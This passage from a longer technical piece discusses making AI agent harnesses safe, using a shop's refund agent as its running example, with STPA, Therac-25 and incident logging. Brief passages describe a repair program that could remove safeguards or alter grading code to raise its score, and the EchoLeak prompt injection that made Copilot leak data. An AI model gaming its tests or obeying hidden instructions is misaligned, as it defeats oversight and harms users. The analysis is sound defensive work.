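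A tester needs at least two models and two harnesses to learn how much the harness matters. Gringras would have concluded that map-reduce makes models much more sycophantic from testing only Opus, and the opposite from testing only Llama 4. Testers should report results separately for each combination of model and harness. Gringras also estimated how reliably a single overall safety score would rank the models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.25 with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. That estimate is too uncertain to support a decision about whether to release a model.

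Testing every combination can be expensive. ARC Prize's 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra, one for each reasoning setting in each harness, cost about $359,000 in total. Few companies could repeat a test on that scale whenever a programmer changes a time-out. The shop could instead run the full test when it changes the model or rewrites the harness, and a short set of forced failures after smaller changes. A pass would apply to a particular version of the agent, which the shop should record.

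## Finding harness faults and limiting their damage

Fault injection exposes a harness fault only if a tester thinks of the error that triggers it, and a source-code scanner such as IAL-Scan finds only the type of fault it was built to find. The shop therefore needs a way to work out what could go wrong before deciding what to test. It also needs limits that still work when the harness has a fault nobody has found.

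### Hazard analysis by control structure

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method associated with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, looks for ways a system could cause harm, including accidents in which every part works as designed. Many older methods divide a system into parts and estimate how often each part fails.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes rental cars that got stuck on a ferry in Washington State. The rental company had fitted them with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferry's motion triggered the device, and nobody could drive the cars off. The double refund also came from components working as designed, since the harness retried as programmed and the provider paid each request it received.

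The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, such as paying for the same kettle twice.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to what and what information comes back.
3. Ask four questions about each command. Could harm follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time?
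4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

In the shop, an employee supervises the harness, and the harness sends commands to the payment provider. The harness also gives the model instructions, but STPA doesn't assume that anyone or anything obeys a command. The table applies the four questions to three of the harness's commands:

| Command | Not given | Given wrongly | Wrong time or order | Too long or too short |
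|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a refund | The customer is told the money is coming, but it never arrives | A second refund goes out while the first is still in progress | The refund goes out before the identity check succeeds | Does not apply |
| Ask an employee for approval | Several small refunds take an order above $100 and nobody checks | The employee gets so many trivial requests that they stop reading them | The request arrives after the payment | Does not apply |
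| Run the agent loop | Nobody handles the complaint | The agent continues after an employee presses Stop | The agent replies before the provider does | The loop runs all night, or ends with a refund unresolved |

Sending a refund is usually harmless, so each entry has to include the context that makes the command unsafe. Leveson and Thomas also recommend describing the true situation and leaving the controller's mistaken information for step 4. For example, "The harness sends a refund while an earlier one is in progress" is an unsafe command, and one possible cause is that the code treats a time-out as a failure.

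An entry belongs in the table even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may not work. For example, the double refund stays even if the provider accepts idempotency keys, since a key could expire before a late retry.

The shop can derive three requirements for its code from the table:

1. The harness must save one key for each item's refund before sending anything and use it for every attempt. While the outcome is unknown, it must block any other payment for that item.
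2. The harness must reject a refund until the identity check has succeeded. If the refund would take the order's total above $100, it must also wait for an employee's approval.
3. The harness must stop after a fixed number of model calls per complaint, or at once if an employee presses Stop. It must pass any unresolved refund to an employee.

A tester can check each requirement with a mock model and a simulated provider. The other entries need requirements too, such as checking the final message against the payment record.

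In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In their example, a user's appointment at a sexual health clinic clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to a colleague. The harm comes from the combination of reading the calendar and sending email, even though no tool has failed.

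The user's interest in privacy and the colleagues' interest in prompt notice became two rules. An email must not contain details that should be kept private from its recipient, and each calendar change must be followed immediately by one email to every attendee. Software outside the agent would check each tool call and block it, allow it, or ask the user. It would also require any missing emails to be sent.

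Doshi and colleagues tested these rules in Alloy, a language for checking formal models. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them, it found none within the length it searched, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The test used a formal model of the system, not a working agent. The rules also rely on each tool to label its data correctly, so a private appointment labeled "public" could still leak.

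Other researchers have applied STPA to the people and software around a model. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) examined tools that use language models to help with safety analysis, and identified hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports released with unresolved errors. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss.

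STPA takes time, and its results depend on what the analysts include in the control structure. Language models may reduce the work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at working through a similar checklist, although people still had to review the output. Doshi and colleagues limit their approach to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent.

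### Limits outside the harness

A safety check inside the harness can fail for the same reason as the code it checks. Suppose the harness limits refunds by counting them in the same record it uses to decide whether to send one. If a crash erases the record, the harness sends the refund again and the count restarts from zero, but a cap at the payment provider would still work.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows how dangerous it can be to remove independent limits. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machine gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. It could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment because equipment in the beam's path absorbed much of the energy. If that equipment was out of position, the patient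 could receive an enormous dose.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks (devices that physically prevent unsafe operation). The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to the book *Safeware*, describes an accident in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. An operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The screen showed that the machine was ready, but when the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed one. The operator, who was used to harmless stops, pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again.

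The doctors had prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died of complications five months later. The machine displayed a low dose because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors. The software let an operator proceed after a pause up to five times before requiring a reset, so the cap, like a step limit on an agent, still left room for serious harm.

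The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25, but its hardware interlocks prevented injuries. This is unusually good evidence for limits that are independent of the software, although the two machines differed in other ways. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 excluded programming errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure.

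AECL fixed several individual faults in the Therac-25 before it made more extensive changes. Leveson and Turner argue that fixing individual faults could not make the machine safe because "there will always be another bug". According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, the final analysis called for ten hardware changes, most importantly interlocks.

Two checks catch more errors when their failures are independent. Suppose the harness's check and the provider's cap each miss one bad refund in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss about one in a million. If a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared cause, such as a faulty record that both use, both will miss about one in 10,000, or about 100 times as many.

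An independent limit should therefore use different code and information, and the agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to change the limit. A circuit breaker in the shop's network library doesn't qualify, nor does a pinned rule, which the model can ignore. The shop could instead ask the provider to cap the agent's refunds at $500 a day, or pay refunds from an account with a small balance.

A safeguard can also lose its independence later. Leveson observed in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the remaining hardware backups. A provider's cap would have the same weakness if the harness could automatically raise it whenever the cap blocked a refund.

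A cap can also block valid refunds, for instance when a whole shipment of kettles arrives broken. And it only limits the damage, since the shop could still lose $500 a day until someone finds the fault.

### Automatic diagnosis and repair

Finding a fault in a long trajectory is slow work, and several research teams have tried to automate it. In *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, Chen and colleagues describe HarnessFix, a program that uses four language-model agents to diagnose and repair a harness:

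1. One agent turns each failed run into a map of its steps. The map shows where the information at each step came from, why the harness moved to the next step, and which code or prompt was responsible.
2. Another traces the failure backward to the responsible steps and groups similar failures.
3. The third selects a type of repair from a fixed list and writes the change. A specification states which files it may edit and which it must leave alone.
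4. The last tests the change on separate tasks. It accepts the change only if it reduces the fault without breaking too many tasks that the agent could already do.

In one case, an agent had to request a payment in a simulated app. Its request lacked the recipient's email address, so no payment request was created. The harness hid the error and reported success, and the agent ended the task. HarnessFix specified a repair that would show the model the error and require evidence of the payment request before the agent could finish.

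The table shows the results with GPT-5 mini, averaged over three runs:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Test tasks | Original harness | Repaired harness | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Research questions | 60 | 43.3% | 61.7% | 18.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 100 | 45.3% | 57.3% | 12.0 |
| AppWorld | Everyday apps | 90 | 36.7% | 43.0% | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified | Command-line work | 34 | 17.6% | 26.5% | 8.9 |

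HarnessFix improved the score on every benchmark with all five models tested, though the gain on Terminal-Bench was only about three tasks. The code changes mattered, since repairs limited to prompts reached only 50.6% on GAIA.

Some of the improvement was specific to the model the harness was repaired for. Four other models gained 5.5 to 9.5 points in the GAIA harness repaired for GPT-5 mini, compared with 14.5 to 17.7 points from repairs made for each of them.

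These figures measure only task completion. HarnessFix's list of repairs includes narrower credentials and approval for high-impact actions, but the researchers didn't measure whether the repaired agents took fewer unsafe actions. A program that optimizes for completed tasks could weaken a safeguard. If an approval request made the refund agent run out of time, removing the request would raise the agent's score.

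In *HarnessRisk*, which deliberately attacks agents, 38% of runs in the Nanobot harness were useful but unsafe, compared with 43% in Hermes and 59% in OpenClaw. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), the paper on HarnessAudit, found more violations in runs with more actions. A repair that keeps an agent working longer could therefore increase both completed tasks and violations.

Later repair programs have much the same gap. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports gains of 9.0 to 10.0 points on three task-performance benchmarks. *ActiveSaddler* (2026) states that its experiments included no dedicated tests of unsafe deployment, and that a production system would need independent safety criteria and checks that updates don't reduce safety.

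Automatic changes to a harness can improve safety when safety is part of the goal. *SafeEvolve* (2026) revised the guidance that a harness gives the model and measured how the agent responded to attacks and harmful requests. With the revised harness, the small model Qwen3.5-4B's harmfulness score on the AgentHarm benchmark fell from 56.45 to 16.80, even though the model wasn't trained further. This result doesn't show that the same method would prevent duplicate payments or runaway loops.

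A repair program also has to avoid attributing a model's limitations to the harness. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) suggests treating the harness as at fault if the model finds the right answer, or succeeds on another attempt, but the run fails because a tool rejects the edit or the loop ends too early. If the tools work and every attempt fails on the substance of the task, the program should leave the harness unchanged. This rule takes less work to apply than a full counterfactual test but is less reliable, because a model may succeed on another attempt by luck.

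Shah and Kathrotia also recommend keeping the grading code and logs in read-only storage so that the repair program can't raise its score by altering the test. For the same reason, the program shouldn't be able to change the shop's spending cap or approval rules.

### Fixed steps or a simple loop

Engineers disagree about how much of an agent's work the harness should control. Some want ordinary code to set the order of steps and call the model only when a step needs judgment. Others prefer a simple loop in which the model decides what to do next.

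*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for control by code. Its example is an agent that must read and summarize each of eight web pages. A model in charge of the loop may read one page twice, skip another or stop early, while a three-line program visits all eight. A model that makes each decision correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, gets 50 in a row right only 61% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy per decision, this rises to 95%. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but only code can guarantee that the loop runs exactly eight times.

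This calculation is too pessimistic for tasks where the agent can correct its errors. Reading a page twice wastes a little money, and a model may later notice that it skipped one. The argument is much stronger for refunds, because the agent can't take back a payment.

Using code to control the agent can also keep contexts short. In Qi and colleagues' design, each model call receives the full context of the functions that called it, but only summaries of work that other functions have finished. An instruction at the top level therefore stays in the context of every call below it.

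Their agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 86.8% of tasks on OSWorld, a test of computer use, with a limit of 15 steps. The same model had scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps, but the two agents may also have differed in ways other than what controlled the loop.

Wei's fixed plan, a graph of steps, is stricter still. If a step fails, the harness first retries it, then changes a small part of the plan, and makes a new plan only if both fail. Wei proves that, under certain assumptions, this process ends.

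A graph alone doesn't provide this guarantee. Wei surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found that repeated failure loops were common in those that used graphs but rare in those that used explicit states and fixed transitions.

Fixed steps work badly when the programmer didn't foresee the situation. A customer who asks for a refund may want a replacement lid, and a plan that ends in a payment has no step for sending one. Wei's design also gives up useful abilities, such as trying two solutions at once and keeping whichever works first. Code also repeats a programmer's mistake exactly, as Knight Capital's order router did.

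The best argument for a simple loop is that it can adapt to such cases and has less code where mistakes can occur. Chen and colleagues' study of 30 agent projects classified 45% of about 57,780 development records as related to the harness, so this code needs a lot of maintenance. Shah and Kathrotia report that a harness tuned for one model often does worse with another, and that manual changes often break tasks that used to work.

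Making a harness more elaborate may also improve results only slightly. In Chen and colleagues' software-repair tests with GPT-5 mini, the minimal harness mini-swe-agent scored 45.3%, while the more elaborate OpenHands and Trae-Agent scored 47.3% and 48.7%. On AppWorld, the more complex harness FullCodeRefl did slightly worse than the simple one. However, HarnessFix raised mini-swe-agent's score to 57.3%, so some added code can help a lot if it addresses faults that occur in practice.

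A simple loop lets the model skip any step that the code doesn't enforce. Qi and colleagues concede that model-led control may suit open-ended work with no known structure, such as brainstorming.

Neither side's main results measure safety, so the shop can't choose by comparing scores. It makes sense to decide by the consequences of each step. The shop should hard-code the order of the identity check, approval and payment. The model can decide how to read the complaint and which photos to examine, because a mistake there is easier to correct. A coding agent needs more freedom, but it should still have a sandbox and an effective limit.

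### What incident records must contain

After an accident, an investigator needs records of what the harness did as well as what the model wrote. The Therac-25 kept only limited records because it had little memory. When another patient received an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the failure. By the account of the hospital physicist in Tyler, AECL said after the first accident there that it knew of no other overdoses.

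Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend recording the inputs and outputs of each component, including the harness code. They also want developers to keep the versions, settings and change history of the system, and details of each tool's state and errors. The table applies their recommendations to the original double refund:

| Record | What it would show |
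|---|---|
| Each context and model output | The model requested one $60 refund |
| Each request the harness sent, with its time and key | The harness sent two requests 30 seconds apart |
| The provider's replies and payment record | The provider was slow and paid both requests |
| Harness version, settings and change history | A programmer had shortened the wait and added a retry |
| Model version, settings and random seeds | What the shop needs to rerun the case |

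An ordinary trajectory might omit the second request, and an investigator could then wrongly blame the provider.

Records are more useful when they connect each step to the code that produced it. In Chen and colleagues' test on 80 failed runs, HarnessFix identified the same responsible step as human reviewers in 55% of cases from the raw record alone. Adding links that showed how information moved between steps raised this to 70%, and adding links to the harness's decisions and code raised it to 85%. Some of the reviewers' labels may be wrong, but a 30-point improvement is large.

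Complete logs can contain customers' private data, so Ezell and colleagues distinguish what belongs in an incident report from what a developer should keep for investigators. The report could include edited logs, the exact model and system version, and a description of the tools. The developer would keep the full logs for a set period, or longer if someone needed to investigate. Some business customers have agreements that prevent the model provider from storing any data, and a full investigation may then be impossible unless the customer keeps its own logs.

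Public databases can't fill this gap because they rely mostly on news reports and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public accounts described the attack but not the design of the surrounding code, so outsiders couldn't fully determine why it worked.

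By August 2025, when Ezell and colleagues wrote, the EU AI Act required providers of AI with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The third draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also asked companies that signed it to report the chain of events and analyze the root cause. But the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information it should use.

These duties apply to providers of the most powerful AI, and probably not to a shop that writes its own harness. Even a model provider with perfect records of its model could have no record of the second refund request.
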